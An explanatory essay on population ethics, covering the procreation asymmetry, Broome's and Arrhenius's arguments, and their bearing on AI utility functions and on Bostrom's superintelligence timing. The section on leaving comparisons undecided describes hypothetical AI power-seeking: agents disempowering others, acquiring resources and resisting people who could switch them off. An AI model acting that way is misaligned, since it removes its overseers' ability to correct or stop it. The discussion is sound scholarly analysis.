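# The procreation asymmetry, the intuition of neutrality and the future of AI

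## Whether to have a child: the asymmetry and its defences

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy about choices that affect who will exist and how many people there will be. One of its best-known problems is the procreation asymmetry, the view that we ought not to create people whose lives would be bad but have no duty to create people whose lives would be good. Many people find both claims obvious, but philosophers have argued since the 1960s over whether anything justifies holding them together. The question also bears on decisions that risk human extinction or create vast numbers of digital minds (minds on computers that may have welfare), because these decisions also affect who will ever live.

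Suppose a couple is deciding whether to have a child. In one version of the case, they know the child would be happy. In another, they know it would inherit a painful disease and be miserable all its life. In both versions, nobody but the child gains or loses either way. The child's welfare is how well its whole life would go for the child itself. Philosophers often represent welfare with numbers, positive for a life worth living and negative for a life worse than no life at all. Here the happy child's life is 80 and the miserable child's is −50. Nobody can measure lives this precisely, but the numbers make the comparisons easier to follow.

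The couple face a question about value (which outcome would be better?) and a question about duty (what ought they to do?). An outcome can be better without anyone having a duty to bring it about. It might be better if a healthy stranger gave a kidney to someone who needs one, yet few people think the stranger does wrong by keeping it. A population axiology is a theory about value only, and ranks outcomes that contain different people or different numbers of people. The simplest, the total view, ranks them by the sum of everyone's welfare. On this view the happy child makes the world better by 80 and the miserable child makes it worse by 50. A duty to have the happy child follows only if we add, as utilitarians usually do, that we must always do what is best. McMahan (1981) observed in *Problems of Population Theory* that, with this addition, it is normally wrong to remain childless.

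The total view implies that, however large and happy a population is, some bigger population of barely good lives would be better. For example, ten billion people at welfare 100 have a total of one trillion, while two trillion people at welfare 1, with lives barely worth living, have a total of two trillion. Derek Parfit, whose *Reasons and Persons* (1984) shaped the field, named this the Repugnant Conclusion, and it troubles even supporters of the total view. The argument for it fails if extra good lives add no value, and Frick (2014), in *'Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People'*, counts this among the attractions of the asymmetry.

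### Narveson's argument

The modern debate began in 1967, when Jan Narveson, in *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, answered the stock objection that utilitarianism obliges us to have as many children as possible, so long as their happiness would exceed their misery. He set aside the effects of a birth on other people, such as the parents' joy or the child's later good works, and asked whether the child's own happiness could be a reason to have the child.

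He began with the utilitarian aim that "everyone should be as happy as possible". This is a claim about every person, logically equivalent to saying that if a person exists, that person should be as happy as possible. The childless couple do not violate it, because they have no child whom they could have made happier.

Narveson thought it was a fallacy to argue for having a happy child on the grounds that the child would raise the general happiness. Suppose the average happiness in a population is 1 and a couple can have a child whose happiness would be 2. Having the child would raise the average. But a king who promised to increase the happiness of his subjects, the Fervians, could also raise their average by annexing a city of very happy Martians. No Fervian would be any happier, because the king would only have changed who counts as a Fervian. The newborn child is no happier than before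 either, since it did not exist before. On Narveson's reading of utilitarianism, a moral reason requires a change in somebody's happiness, and he found no such change here.

The utilitarian J. J. C. Smart had admitted that he preferred a universe of two million happy beings to one of a million, all equally happy. Narveson replied that this was a matter of taste. He argued that insisting on the larger universe amounts to saying that we must go out of our way to create occasions for doing good, but nobody thinks the duty to keep promises obliges us to make as many promises as we can.

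Narveson supposed that we have a duty to reduce the suffering of anyone who suffers. We comply with this duty if we relieve the sufferer or if there is no sufferer in the first place, and we can break it only in a case where someone suffers. A couple who knowingly have a child with an incurable painful disease bring about such a case, which they could have avoided. So the child's foreseeable misery is a reason not to have it, while a possible child's happiness is no reason to have it.

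The logic explains why a couple with no child break no duty towards one, but not why the duties that a birth can break should concern only suffering. Narveson saw this difficulty. If we had a duty to make everyone as happy as possible, we would break it by having any child who would be less happy than possible, and that means almost any child. He concluded that there is no such duty. The asymmetry in his result therefore comes largely from the duties he started with.

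In *Moral Problems of Population* (1973), Narveson summed up the position: "We are in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Decades later, he had moved some way from it. In *Population and Having Children Now*, he reported that he had long since given up utilitarianism. He still denied that birth benefits the child, because there is nobody there to receive the benefit. But he now answered "of course" when considering whether the happiness of possible children is a reason to have them. He wrote that good lives are a good thing, though people may have children or not as it suits them, provided they can bear the costs and injure nobody else.

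### What the asymmetry claims

McMahan named the asymmetry. In his formulation, the fact that a life would be worse than no life is a strong moral reason against creating it, but the fact that a life would be worth living is no reason, or only a relatively weak one, to create it. Most later writers omit the qualification about a weak reason. Frick separates a claim about reasons from a claim about value, and both differ from a claim about duty.

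| Claim | If the life would be bad | If the life would be good |
|---|---|---|
| Asymmetry of duty | We ought not to create it | We have no duty to create it |
| Asymmetry of reasons | Strong moral reason against | No moral reason for, on the child's account |
| Asymmetry of value | The world is worse | The world is not better |
| Intuition of neutrality | (No claim) | The world is neither better nor worse |

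The claim about duty is the easiest to accept. Someone can hold that a happy child would make the world better, and even that this is some reason to have the child, and still deny that the couple has a duty to do so.

The last row is the intuition of neutrality, which the philosopher John Broome introduced in *Weighing Lives*. *The intuition of neutrality and consequentialist thinking* retells his example of a couple who stay childless because they expect to live better without children. Many people tend to see no moral reason for the couple to have a child, not even a slight one that their own interests had to outweigh. The intuition covers a range of welfare levels, called the neutral range, which may or may not have an upper limit. It goes further than the asymmetry of value, since it also denies that an extra good life makes the world worse. Broome argued against it for almost fifteen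 years, on the ground that it does not fit into a consistent ranking, but according to Frick he still found it appealing.

McMahan (2024), in *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?*, distinguishes the asymmetry from the claim that having a happy child is permissible. He was replying to the philosopher Christopher Belshaw, who accepts the asymmetry but rejects that claim.

### Who could complain?

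A simpler defence than Narveson's logic appeals to complaints. If the couple have the miserable child, that child will have a grievance against them, but if they decline to have the happy child, nobody will. McMahan suspected that Narveson was relying on this thought, and showed why he needed it. If birth can neither harm nor benefit a child, as Narveson insisted, then it does not harm the miserable child, and his argument no longer explains why the couple should not have that child. Saying that every duty is owed to someone does not help, because if the couple refrain from having the miserable child, there is nobody to whom they owed the duty. The defence works only if a duty requires that breaking it would wrong somebody.

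A different example defeats this defence. Suppose a woman has a temporary medical condition. If she conceives now, she will have a daughter, Ann, whose welfare will be 40. If she waits two months, the condition will clear and she will have Beth, whose welfare will be 80. Beth would be a different person, from a different egg and sperm. Waiting has no drawbacks, and almost everyone judges that the woman should wait. But if she conceives now, nobody can complain. Ann has a life worth living and could not have had a better one, since she would otherwise never have existed, and Beth never exists. This is the non-identity problem, which Parfit made famous. It is hard to dismiss as a quirk, because the judgement is about as firm as it is when treatment during pregnancy would raise Ann's own welfare from 40 to 80. In that case, Ann would have a complaint if she went untreated. The problem also arises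 for large social policies, because they alter when people meet and conceive. After several generations, perhaps nobody alive would have existed without the policy. By the same reasoning, it would then wrong none of them even if it ruined their world.

Person-affecting views hold that what matters is how our choices affect particular people, and the example separates two kinds. On a *narrow* view, an outcome is worse for people only if someone who exists in it is worse off than she could have been, or has a bad life. Having Ann is then no worse than having Beth. On a *wide* view, which McMahan called "broad", an outcome can be worse for people because another would have been better for different people. The woman should then wait, because having Beth gives someone a life at 80 and having Ann gives someone a life at 40. This is the right conclusion about Ann and Beth, but the wide view conflicts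 with the asymmetry. If Beth's life at 80 is a good done to Beth, then the first couple, choosing between a child at 80 and no child, also have a reason to do someone that good.

The narrow view has another problem. Frick imagines a forced choice between creating J, who will live in agony for 25 years, and K, who will live in agony for 50. Creating J is the sensible choice. But if only those who end up existing can complain, we wrong whichever person we create and should have created the other. On this view, no one can find out what is right before acting. Other repairs restrict concern to people who already exist, or to people who will exist whatever we do. Neither Ann nor Beth belongs to either group, so these views also fail to explain the reason to wait.

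### Frick's conditional reasons

Frick thinks that all these theories reject the wrong part of the total view. They differ from it on whose welfare counts, but keep its assumption that welfare is something to promote, so that more of it is better. On that assumption, making an existing person happier and creating a new happy person are two ways of promoting the same value. Few other values work like this. Justice matters, for example, but nobody thinks we should create more people so that they can treat one another justly.

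Frick takes promising, which Narveson had mentioned in passing, as his main model. We have a reason not to make a promise we won't be able to keep, but no reason to make one merely because we would keep it. The reason to keep promises applies only if we have made a promise to somebody. Frick holds that our reasons to give people welfare likewise apply only if those people exist.

He argues that people's welfare matters only because people themselves matter. In his view, a person matters because of properties she has, such as having a good of her own and being able to choose her ends, and someone who never exists has no properties. So when a couple stay childless, it is true that their possible daughter is not happy, but there is no one for whose sake this should concern anybody.

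So far this explains only why the couple have no reason to create the happy child. To explain why they have a reason against creating the miserable one, Frick appeals to a conditional moral standard, that if I create a person, her life must be worth living. The couple meet this standard equally well by having a happy child or no child, and violate it only by having the miserable child. For Ann and Beth he adds a selection requirement, that anyone who is going to create one person or another should create the one who would be better off. The woman need not have a child, but if she does, it should be Beth.

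This is a real advance on the complaint theory, since it delivers both halves of the asymmetry and the verdict on waiting. Trouble starts when there are more than two options. Elliott Thornley, in *The Procreation Asymmetry, Improvable-Life Avoidance, and Impairable-Life Acceptance*, presses the point against recent complaint theories, including one by Joe Horton. Suppose that we can bring about any one of these outcomes:

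- Amy alone, at welfare 1
- Amy and Bobby, each at 49
- Bobby alone, at 100

On Horton's theory, a person has a reasonable objection if she exists and some alternative would have been better for her, provided (among other conditions) that nobody could reasonably object to that alternative. If we create both people at 49, Bobby can object, because he could have had 100. If we create Amy alone at 1, she cannot object, because the only outcome better for her was the one with both at 49, and Bobby could have objected to that. The theory therefore has the very hard to believe implication that it is permissible to create Amy with a life barely worth living, but wrong to create her with a far better life alongside Bobby, whose life is just as good as hers.

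Thornley does not direct this objection at Frick, but a version of it seems to apply to his view. Suppose we measure our conditional reasons by how far each person's life falls short of the best we could have given that person. If Amy exists alone at 1, she falls short by 48. If Amy and Bobby both exist at 49, Amy does not fall short but Bobby falls short by 51, so this outcome comes out worse than Amy alone at 1. Frick could measure the reasons in another way, but he needs some rule for cases like this, and the analogy with promises does not supply one.

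A different reply questions the condition itself. Some critics do not feel neutral about a wonderful life. A woman might learn that a stranger once considered the whole course of her possible life, with its friendships and disappointments, and gave up a free afternoon to create her. It would be natural for her to thank him, much as she would thank someone who had saved her life. If she is glad that he acted, she should see some reason to do the same for another person. This argument appeals to what the stranger did for her, so it does not treat people as containers for welfare, which was Frick's charge against the total view.

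Frick grants, following McMahan, that a life worth living can be good for the person who has it, even though never existing would not have been worse for her. So he has to answer that this good gives a reason only once there is someone to receive it. The woman's gratitude does not refute him, since she exists to feel it, but it does make his condition seem less obvious, because the stranger seems to have acted for a good reason before she existed. However, people are also grateful for gifts that nobody owed them, so the case supports a reason to create happy people but does not undermine the asymmetry of duty.

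McMahan now defends a similar position, a weaker asymmetry on which we have a moral reason to create well-off people, but a weaker one than our reason not to create people who would be equally badly off. Part of his argument is that the good things in a life might give us a reason to create it, and might also offset the bad things in it. Someone who accepts the full asymmetry must deny that they give us a reason but accept that they offset the bad. If they didn't offset the bad, the pains of any ordinary child would count against creating it and nothing would counterbalance them, so having children would be wrong in general, a conclusion David Benatar reaches by a different argument. McMahan finds no good argument for treating goods and evils so differently, and his weaker view keeps procreation generally permissible.

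### How many people share the intuition

Much of this literature assumes that the asymmetry is common sense. Spears (2019), in *The Asymmetry of Population Ethics*, tested this assumption with American respondents online. They read about a happy couple with two children who were considering a third, and judged whether each of several facts counted morally for having the child, counted against it, or was irrelevant. One fact was that the child would have an especially good life, and another was that it would have an especially bad one. Of 232 people, 74.1% said that both facts mattered, and 12.5% said, in line with the asymmetry, that only the bad life did. In a second group of 186, who answered on a nine-point scale, the figures were 74.7% and 15.1%.

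The results of a further experiment with 426 people fit a weaker asymmetry better, one in which the reason to have a happy child is "relatively weak". Spears varied the child's quality of life from 0 to 10. Each extra point raised the share of people who counted it in favour of having the child by about 5 percentage points, and lowered the share who counted it against by about 9. Spears warns against reading much into this difference. Fewer people counted both the good life and the bad life as relevant when they were asked about the good life first, mainly among those who did badly on a short test of reflective thinking.

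Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, asked about value instead. In one of their nine experiments, 157 people imagined a world of a million people with neutral lives and rated the addition of one more person on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant that the world was equally good. The average rating was 5.06 for adding an extremely happy person and 3.08 for adding an extremely unhappy one, almost the same distance from the midpoint. A second experiment, with 369 people and a world that was either empty or held ten billion people, again found no asymmetry. On average, participants were not neutral about adding happy people. A minority may still have been neutral, since about a fifth of respondents in Spears's data called the good life irrelevant.

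The same team found that people clearly gave more weight to suffering than to happiness when they judged whole populations. Participants said about 62% of a population would have to be happy for its existence to be better than its non-existence, even when the happiness and the suffering were mild and equally intense. Bruers (2025), in *Evaluation 1 of "Population ethical intuitions"*, notes that these results seem to contradict each other and that such surveys can hardly avoid framing effects. People may give suffering even more weight when asked how they would act. *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes*, a paper from the advocacy group Center for Reducing Suffering, cites a pilot in which people wanted roughly 100 happy lives for each unhappy one before they would press a button to create a new world.

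These findings are evidence against the claim that most people hold the asymmetry of value or the strict asymmetry of reasons. They do not test the asymmetry of duty, because neither team asked whether it is wrong for a couple who could have a happy child to have none. Caviola and colleagues acknowledge that people may think it is forbidden to create an unhappy person, and good but not required to create a happy one.

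## Giving an AI a complete ranking of outcomes

A couple can decide against having a child without settling whether the world would have been better with the child in it, but an AI that chooses by maximising a number has to settle such questions. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019), the computer scientist Peter Eckersley took this as a reason a powerful AI should not have a utility function.

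A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, and an AI that has one tries to bring about the outcome with the highest number. Any two numbers can be compared, so the function gives a complete ranking, meaning that for any two outcomes, however different the people in them, either one is better or they are equally good. Eckersley had in mind both future systems that act without their designers' input and more ordinary ones, such as a program that helps a hospital allocate doctors' time. That program has to trade off the length of people's lives, the quality of their lives and their fertility, which affects who will be born.

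Eckersley relied on proofs by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius that no complete ranking can satisfy certain convictions about population. Broome's argument against the intuition of neutrality is simpler and shows how the problem arises.

### Broome's argument against neutrality

Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, considers whether "neutral" could mean "equally good". At most one welfare level can be neutral in this sense, while the intuition covers a range. Suppose a man will have a welfare of 8 whatever we do, and we could add a woman at 7 or at 3, both within the neutral range. If "neutral" meant "equally good", each world with the woman would be exactly as good as the world without her, so the two worlds with her would be equally good. But the world with her at 7 is better, because she is better off there and the man fares the same in both.

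Broome therefore reads "neutral" as "neither better nor worse". He gives the example of Sartre's student, who had to choose between staying in France with his mother, who desperately needed him, and leaving to join the Free French. Perhaps neither option was better, but that doesn't mean they were exactly equal. If they had been, any small improvement to one would have made it better than the other. On this reading, the world with the woman at 7 can be better than the world with her at 3, although neither is better or worse than the world without her.

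A different problem now appears. Compare three outcomes:

- A: the man has 8 and the woman does not exist
- B: the man has 8 and the woman has 3
- C: the man has 6 and the woman has 7

C is better than B, because the woman gains 4, the man loses only 2, and they end up more equal. B is not worse than A, because it only adds a neutral life. It follows that C is not worse than A, since if A were better than C, it would also be better than B. Yet the change from A to C harms the man and otherwise only adds a neutral life, and something bad plus something neutral ought to be bad on balance. Broome calls this kind of neutrality greedy, because it offsets the man's loss. In other cases it offsets gains, and leaving people out of the world can offset gains or losses just as adding them can.

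Greediness matters because we normally rely on neutrality when we ignore a policy's effects on population. Broome's main example is global warming. His later essay *Climate Change and Population Ethics* cites an estimate that it will kill around 7 million people a year in 2100 if the world carries on as usual, and around 1.5 million with moderate efforts. Global warming will also change how many people ever live, since many of those it kills would have had descendants, and mass migration will affect population size. These changes persist through later generations, so Broome expects the total change in the number of people to be large. If the added or missing lives are neutral, they can cancel out the badness of the deaths, and we would have to conclude that global warming is probably not bad. Broome finds this absurd and gives up the intuition as a claim about value.

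That leaves a single neutral level. Adding a life above it makes the world better, and adding a life below it makes the world worse. In the simplest version, each life's score is its welfare minus the neutral level, and we add up the scores. With the level at 0, this is the total view, which implies the Repugnant Conclusion. With the level at 10, adding ten people at welfare 5 makes the world worse by 50, but adding one person at −10 makes it worse by only 20. It would then be better to add one person with a bad life than ten people with good ones. *An Impossibility Theorem in Population Axiology with Weak Ordering Assumptions* (Arrhenius 1999) gives this example and calls the result a Sadistic Conclusion.

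Broome's own theory, in *Weighing Lives*, is that there is one neutral level but its position is vague. Suppose it lies somewhere between 0 and 10, and nothing makes any exact point the right one. On the simple scoring, C is better than A if the level is below 5 and worse if it is above 5, so we cannot say which is better. As with a neutral range, the man's loss doesn't settle the matter. But his loss counts in full wherever the level lies, so we no longer need to suppose that adding the woman cancels it.

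Broome also accepts that neutrality may still hold as a claim about duty. Just as the couple may have no duty to have a happy child, perhaps we may ignore global warming's effects on population, even though they could be very good or very bad. That would help people decide what to do, but anyone writing a utility function would still have to put a value on those lives.

### Arrhenius's theorem

Broome's argument rules out a neutral range. Arrhenius's theorems are more general, since they do not assume that adding people is neutral. The simple one below follows the proof in Thomas, in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*, and compares four populations:

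- W: ten people at welfare 100
- X: the same ten at 101, and a million more people at 1
- Y: 1,000,010 people at 2
- Z: 1,000,010 people at 3

| Condition | What it requires, roughly | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance Addition | Making everyone better off and adding lives worth living does not make a population worse | X is not worse than W |
| Inequality Aversion | Gains to enough of the worst off can make up for a loss to the best off, if everyone ends up equal | Y is at least as good as X |
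| Egalitarian Dominance | Of two populations of the same size, one is better if its members are all equally well off and better off than anyone in the other | Z is better than Y |
| Quality | Some equal population of very happy people is at least as good as any population of lives barely worth living | W is at least as good as Z |

In a complete ranking, "not worse" means "at least as good". So X is at least as good as W, Y is at least as good as X, and Z is better than Y, which makes Z better than W. This contradicts the Quality Condition, which implies that W is at least as good as Z. The exact numbers do not matter. The million stands for however many people are needed for their gains from 1 to 2 to make up for what the first ten lose. Anyone who thinks ten people are too few for the Quality Condition can start with ten billion.

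We could escape this result by dropping a condition. Without the Quality Condition, we would have to accept the Repugnant Conclusion, and perhaps something worse. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, describes a related paradox that may force us to accept a Very Repugnant Conclusion, on which a population with any number of terrible lives, plus enough lives barely worth living, is better than one in which everyone is very happy. Without Inequality Aversion, a loss to a few of the best off could outweigh gains to any number of the worst off. Hardly anyone would give up Egalitarian Dominance.

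In his 1999 theorem, Arrhenius derives a contradiction without Dominance Addition, which looks like the easiest condition to drop. A neutral level of 10 violates Dominance Addition, since the million lives at 1 then make X much worse than W. In its place, Arrhenius assumes that adding people with good lives is at least as good as adding people with bad ones. He also assumes a limit to how many very happy people should drop to a barely good life to spare one person a slightly bad one. He combines these assumptions with a variant of the Quality Condition and the other two conditions.

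Mixing theories doesn't help much either. Eckersley considers giving weight to both total and average welfare, but if the population grew large enough, the average would make almost no difference.

Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels have questioned whether "better than" is transitive, that is, whether A must be better than C if A is better than B and B is better than C. If it isn't, all four verdicts in the table can be true together. But many philosophers regard transitivity as part of what "better" means. A non-transitive ranking would also be awkward to build into an AI, because an AI that accepted any change to something at least as good could go from W to X, Y, Z and back to W forever, willing each time to pay a little for the improvement from Y to Z.

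Arrhenius (2004), in *The Paradoxes of Future Generations and Normative Theory*, asks whether such paradoxes disappear if we restate them as claims about what we ought to do. Even if they do, an AI that ranks outcomes by value would still face the original versions.

### Leaving comparisons undecided

Eckersley prefers to give up completeness and let the ranking leave some pairs of outcomes undecided. He thinks it would be irresponsible to build any one of the disputed answers into an AI while people disagree so much about them. Arrhenius proved his 1999 theorem for incomplete rankings as well, so at least one condition still goes unmet. But an incomplete ranking can leave the relevant outcomes undecided instead of ranking them in a way that contradicts the condition.

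His first theorem is that at least two of the conditions in a cycle must be undecided. Suppose we leave open only the comparison between W and Z. The other three verdicts still imply that Z is better than W, so that comparison isn't open. The same happens if we leave open any other single comparison.

Broome's vague neutral level, which Eckersley mentions as a plausible example, leaves two comparisons in the cycle unsettled. If the level lies somewhere between 0 and 10, Y is still better than X and Z is still better than Y, because these populations are the same size. But X and Z each have a million more people than W, so both are much better than W if the level is 0 and much worse if it is 10. The ranking may still fail only the Quality Condition, rather than two conditions. As Thomas notes, Arrhenius usually requires only that X is not worse than W, and this requirement is met if the two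 are incomparable.

Eckersley's second theorem concerns an AI that assumes some complete ranking is correct but is unsure which. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the four conditions. The AI's probabilities that the correct ranking violates each condition must therefore add up to at least 100%, so at least one of these probabilities is 25% or more. For a cycle of *n* steps, the 25% becomes 1/*n*. The AI could still be nearly certain that three of the conditions are true and the fourth is false.

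He also proposed two unproven conjectures about certainty and power. The first is that powerful agents with certain, open-ended goals will almost always try to disempower other agents, who might otherwise get in the way. The second is that powerful agents with uncertain goals will not do this unless the other agents are likely to threaten a wide range of goals. He supports these conjectures partly by comparing such agents to totalitarian movements, which have often claimed moral certainty.

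The second conjecture seems doubtful. An AI might be unsure whether W or Z is better but still be sure that money, computers and freedom from interference would help it bring about either. People who can switch it off also threaten almost any goal of the AI's, so Eckersley's exception may cover the most worrying case.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves a narrower link between uncertainty and deference. It studies a game in which a robot tries to satisfy a human's preferences but has to learn them from the human's choices. The robot can act at once, do nothing, or defer to the human, who then lets it proceed or switches it off. If the human's rationality is limited, the robot will remain under supervision only if it takes account of its own uncertainty about what the human wants. Taking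 account of that uncertainty does not guarantee that it will remain under supervision. The result also concerns uncertainty about a person's preferences, and an AI could be certain of those while being unsure about population ethics.

### How an undecided AI would act

An incomplete ranking does not determine what the AI should do when it is undecided. Eckersley suggests that it could do nothing, choose at random, treat the options as equally good, search for a clearly better one, ask a human, or do research to break the tie. An AI that estimates how likely each option is to be best could act when one is sufficiently more likely than the others, and otherwise ask a human. He admits that none of these responses to indecision is ideal.

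Broome's climate example suggests that the difficulty is worse. Almost any large policy affects how many people will live, so an AI with a wide neutral range would be undecided about many of them. It might be unable to conclude that preventing millions of deaths was an improvement. Doing nothing would also affect the population, so it would not be a neutral option.

Asking people seems better, because it leaves the decision with someone who can answer for it. But people hold the conflicting convictions themselves, and Eckersley expects these to show up in supervisors' decisions. A supervisor who considered one step at a time might approve the changes from W to X, X to Y and Y to Z. The AI would then reach Z with approval for every step, even if the same supervisor would have rejected a direct change from W to Z.

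Another worry is that others could exploit an AI with incomplete preferences. Suppose its plan will lead to a world where the man has 8 and the woman never exists. Someone offers it a different plan, on which she will exist at 3. The AI regards this as neither better nor worse, and accepts. It then accepts a plan on which she won't exist and the man will have 7, because greedy neutrality implies that this change is also neither better nor worse, despite his loss. The AI has made the man worse off for nobody's benefit.

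According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Gustafsson gave the most extensive version of this argument in 2022, to defend completeness. Thornley replied in 2023 that the agent is safe if it never accepts anything worse than an option it has already turned down, and Petersen made the reply more precise with a formal rule. In the example, the AI has turned down the plan with the man at 8, so it now refuses the plan with him at 7. This seems to answer the objection, but the AI has to remember what it turned down, and two AIs with the same preferences may choose differently because they received different offers in the past.

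Risky choices raise a problem that the rule does not solve. Suppose again that the neutral level is somewhere between 0 and 10. An AI can either add one person at 5, or toss a coin and add two people at 6 on heads and nobody on tails. The coin toss has an expected score 1 higher wherever the level lies. But two people at 6 are better than one at 5 only if the level is below 7, and nobody is better than one at 5 only if the level is above 5. Neither condition holds across the whole range, so the AI should apparently toss the coin even though it can be sure in advance that it won't be able to call the result better than adding one person at 5.

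*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that the conflict is general. Negative Dominance is the principle that we should prefer one gamble to another only if we prefer some possible result of the first to some possible result of the second. Independence is a standard axiom that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble should not change which we prefer. The two principles are incompatible if preferences are incomplete over a rich enough set of options. A designer who wants an AI to have incomplete preferences may therefore have to give up one of them.

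### Current models and written principles

OpenAI's Model Spec, a set of written principles for how its current models should behave, does not rank possible worlds. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) reorganises the guidance around five values: models should stay faithful to what people intend, avoid doing harm, be honest and open, support people's ability to choose for themselves, and take care over their work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, observes that these values often conflict. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the Spec's chain of command explains which instructions apply and how to resolve conflicts. The chain of command orders instructions by authority, which does not determine whether W is better than Z.

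In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model takes away people's agency if it decides for itself what they want, or "what future society should choose". OpenAI says the model should instead point out what people may have overlooked and leave the decision to them. This is close to Eckersley's suggestion of asking for supervision, though OpenAI's reason is respect for human agency rather than the impossibility theorems.

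Some training methods still use complete rankings. Benavoli and colleagues describe a common one in which people compare two answers from a language model and must pick one, even if they find them incomparable. A reward model learns from these choices to predict which answers people prefer, and developers use its predictions to adjust the language model. Someone who must choose between incomparable answers may choose differently on another day, and Benavoli and colleagues prove that she will then appear irrational to the AI. Eckersley had already argued that learning from human feedback does not avoid the theorems if it produces a complete ranking. He added that learning from feedback may favour person-affecting views, because only people who already exist can give it.

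However, ranking answers differs from ranking the worlds that those answers describe or bring about. A language model's answers about population ethics might all score well even if the model has no stable preference between W and Z. Nor can we tell from the Model Spec whether a model has such a preference, since OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect it. Eckersley's objection applies more directly to an AI that plans by comparing whole outcomes, and to tools like the hospital program if their designers specify exactly what to maximise.

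## Whether to risk extinction to build superintelligence

Deciding whether to build a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than humans at almost everything, also means comparing outcomes that contain different people. Such an AI might cure ageing and disease, or it might kill everyone. How much risk is worth taking depends partly on whether we count only the people alive now or also those who might live after them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom worked through both assumptions in papers written 23 years apart and reached very different results.

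### Bostrom's two papers

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003) starts from the total view and concludes that safety matters far more than speed in developing technology. Bostrom estimated that our supercluster of galaxies contains about ten trillion stars and supposed that ten billion people could live around each. Every second of delay in settling them would then lose more than ten trillion possible lives. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would lose only a tiny fraction of the possible lives, while extinction would lose them all. Bostrom calculated that a delay of over ten million years would be worth it to lower existential risk by one percentage point, where an existential risk is a risk of destroying Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically limiting its potential. The argument became one of the foundations of longtermism, the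 view that the far future should be a leading concern today because so many people may live in it.

The 2003 paper also discusses utilitarians with a person-affecting view. For them, extinction would be bad mainly because it would cut about 40 years from the life of each person alive. But if people alive today might survive to enjoy far better technology, these utilitarians would also have a reason to develop it quickly, since many people will otherwise die of old age before it arrives.

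Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a working paper, does the calculation for existing people. They have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Where *x* is the probability of failure, launching raises life expectancy if

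(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. If success gave people only 60 years, the limit would be 33%, or 67% if those years were also twice as good as life now. Bostrom rejects the comparison with Russian roulette and instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation, because the patient will also die without the operation.

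The case for delaying superintelligence depends heavily on whose lives count, as a rough calculation shows if we count all lives equally, however long they last. About 170,000 people die every day, so if superintelligence would have saved them all, a year's delay would lead to about 62 million more deaths. Suppose that 10¹⁶ people could live in the future, a number that Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, considers possible if things go smoothly. The delay would then prevent more deaths than it causes if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 6 in a billion. If only the 8 billion people alive now count, it would have to lower the risk by more than about 0.8 percentage points, over a million times as much.

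### How long to wait

Most of the 2026 paper is about when to launch. In the basic timing model, about one person in 40 dies each year before the launch, and safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe by a fixed percentage of itself each year. Bostrom's formula implies that we should launch once the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

Here *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and *r* is the rate at which the risk falls. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% of itself each year. The best time to launch is after about 8.8 years, when the risk is still 32%. Waiting another year would cut the risk by about 1.6 percentage points. But 2.5% of people would die during that year, and about two thirds of them would have survived a launch, so waiting would no longer be worthwhile.

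The table applies the formula to other rates of progress.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk at which to launch | Delay if the risk starts at 50% | Delay if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | 14 years |
| 5% | 32% | 8.8 years | 18 years |
| 20% | 10% | 7.3 years | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3% | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Very slow progress favours an early launch because waiting achieves little, and very fast progress favours one because the work is soon done.

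Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them, and when Bostrom allows for this caution, the best delays in his models get longer. They also get longer if people care less about years in the distant future, unless life after the launch would be so much better that impatient people would want to launch sooner. He also expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system that they could launch, since they can then study the system itself. In his models, it is therefore often best to reach that point quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. If tests can reveal how dangerous the system is, it is better to choose the launch date based on the results than to fix it in advance.

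Bostrom says that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. It leaves out future generations and digital minds, and its models assume that someone controls the timing of superintelligence, when nobody does. An attempt to pause might drive development into secret or military projects, or become a permanent ban. On the other hand, if we could foresee an anti-ageing breakthrough without superintelligence, it might make sense to wait 50 years.

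### Objections to the 2026 paper

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström finds Bostrom's paper reckless. He objects that it counts only people alive today, and mostly their welfare rather than what they want. He thinks that if we asked people what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept in return for living to 1,000, most would find even 1% absurd. He also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent, and thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a gamble. Bostrom says he is examining only one perspective, but Häggström calls this a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown the conclusions.

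Bostrom answered similar criticism online by saying that he would not endorse this perspective all things considered, but that it might be one component of a more plausible view, so he thinks it is worth finding out what it implies. This is a reasonable defence of doing the calculation, but it does not tell us how much the results would change once we add the other components. If people had a fairly modest concern for later generations, and would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for them, the results could change considerably. In the example with a 50% risk falling by 5% a year, they could wait almost 22 years instead of 8.8, and the risk at launch would be 16% instead of 32%.

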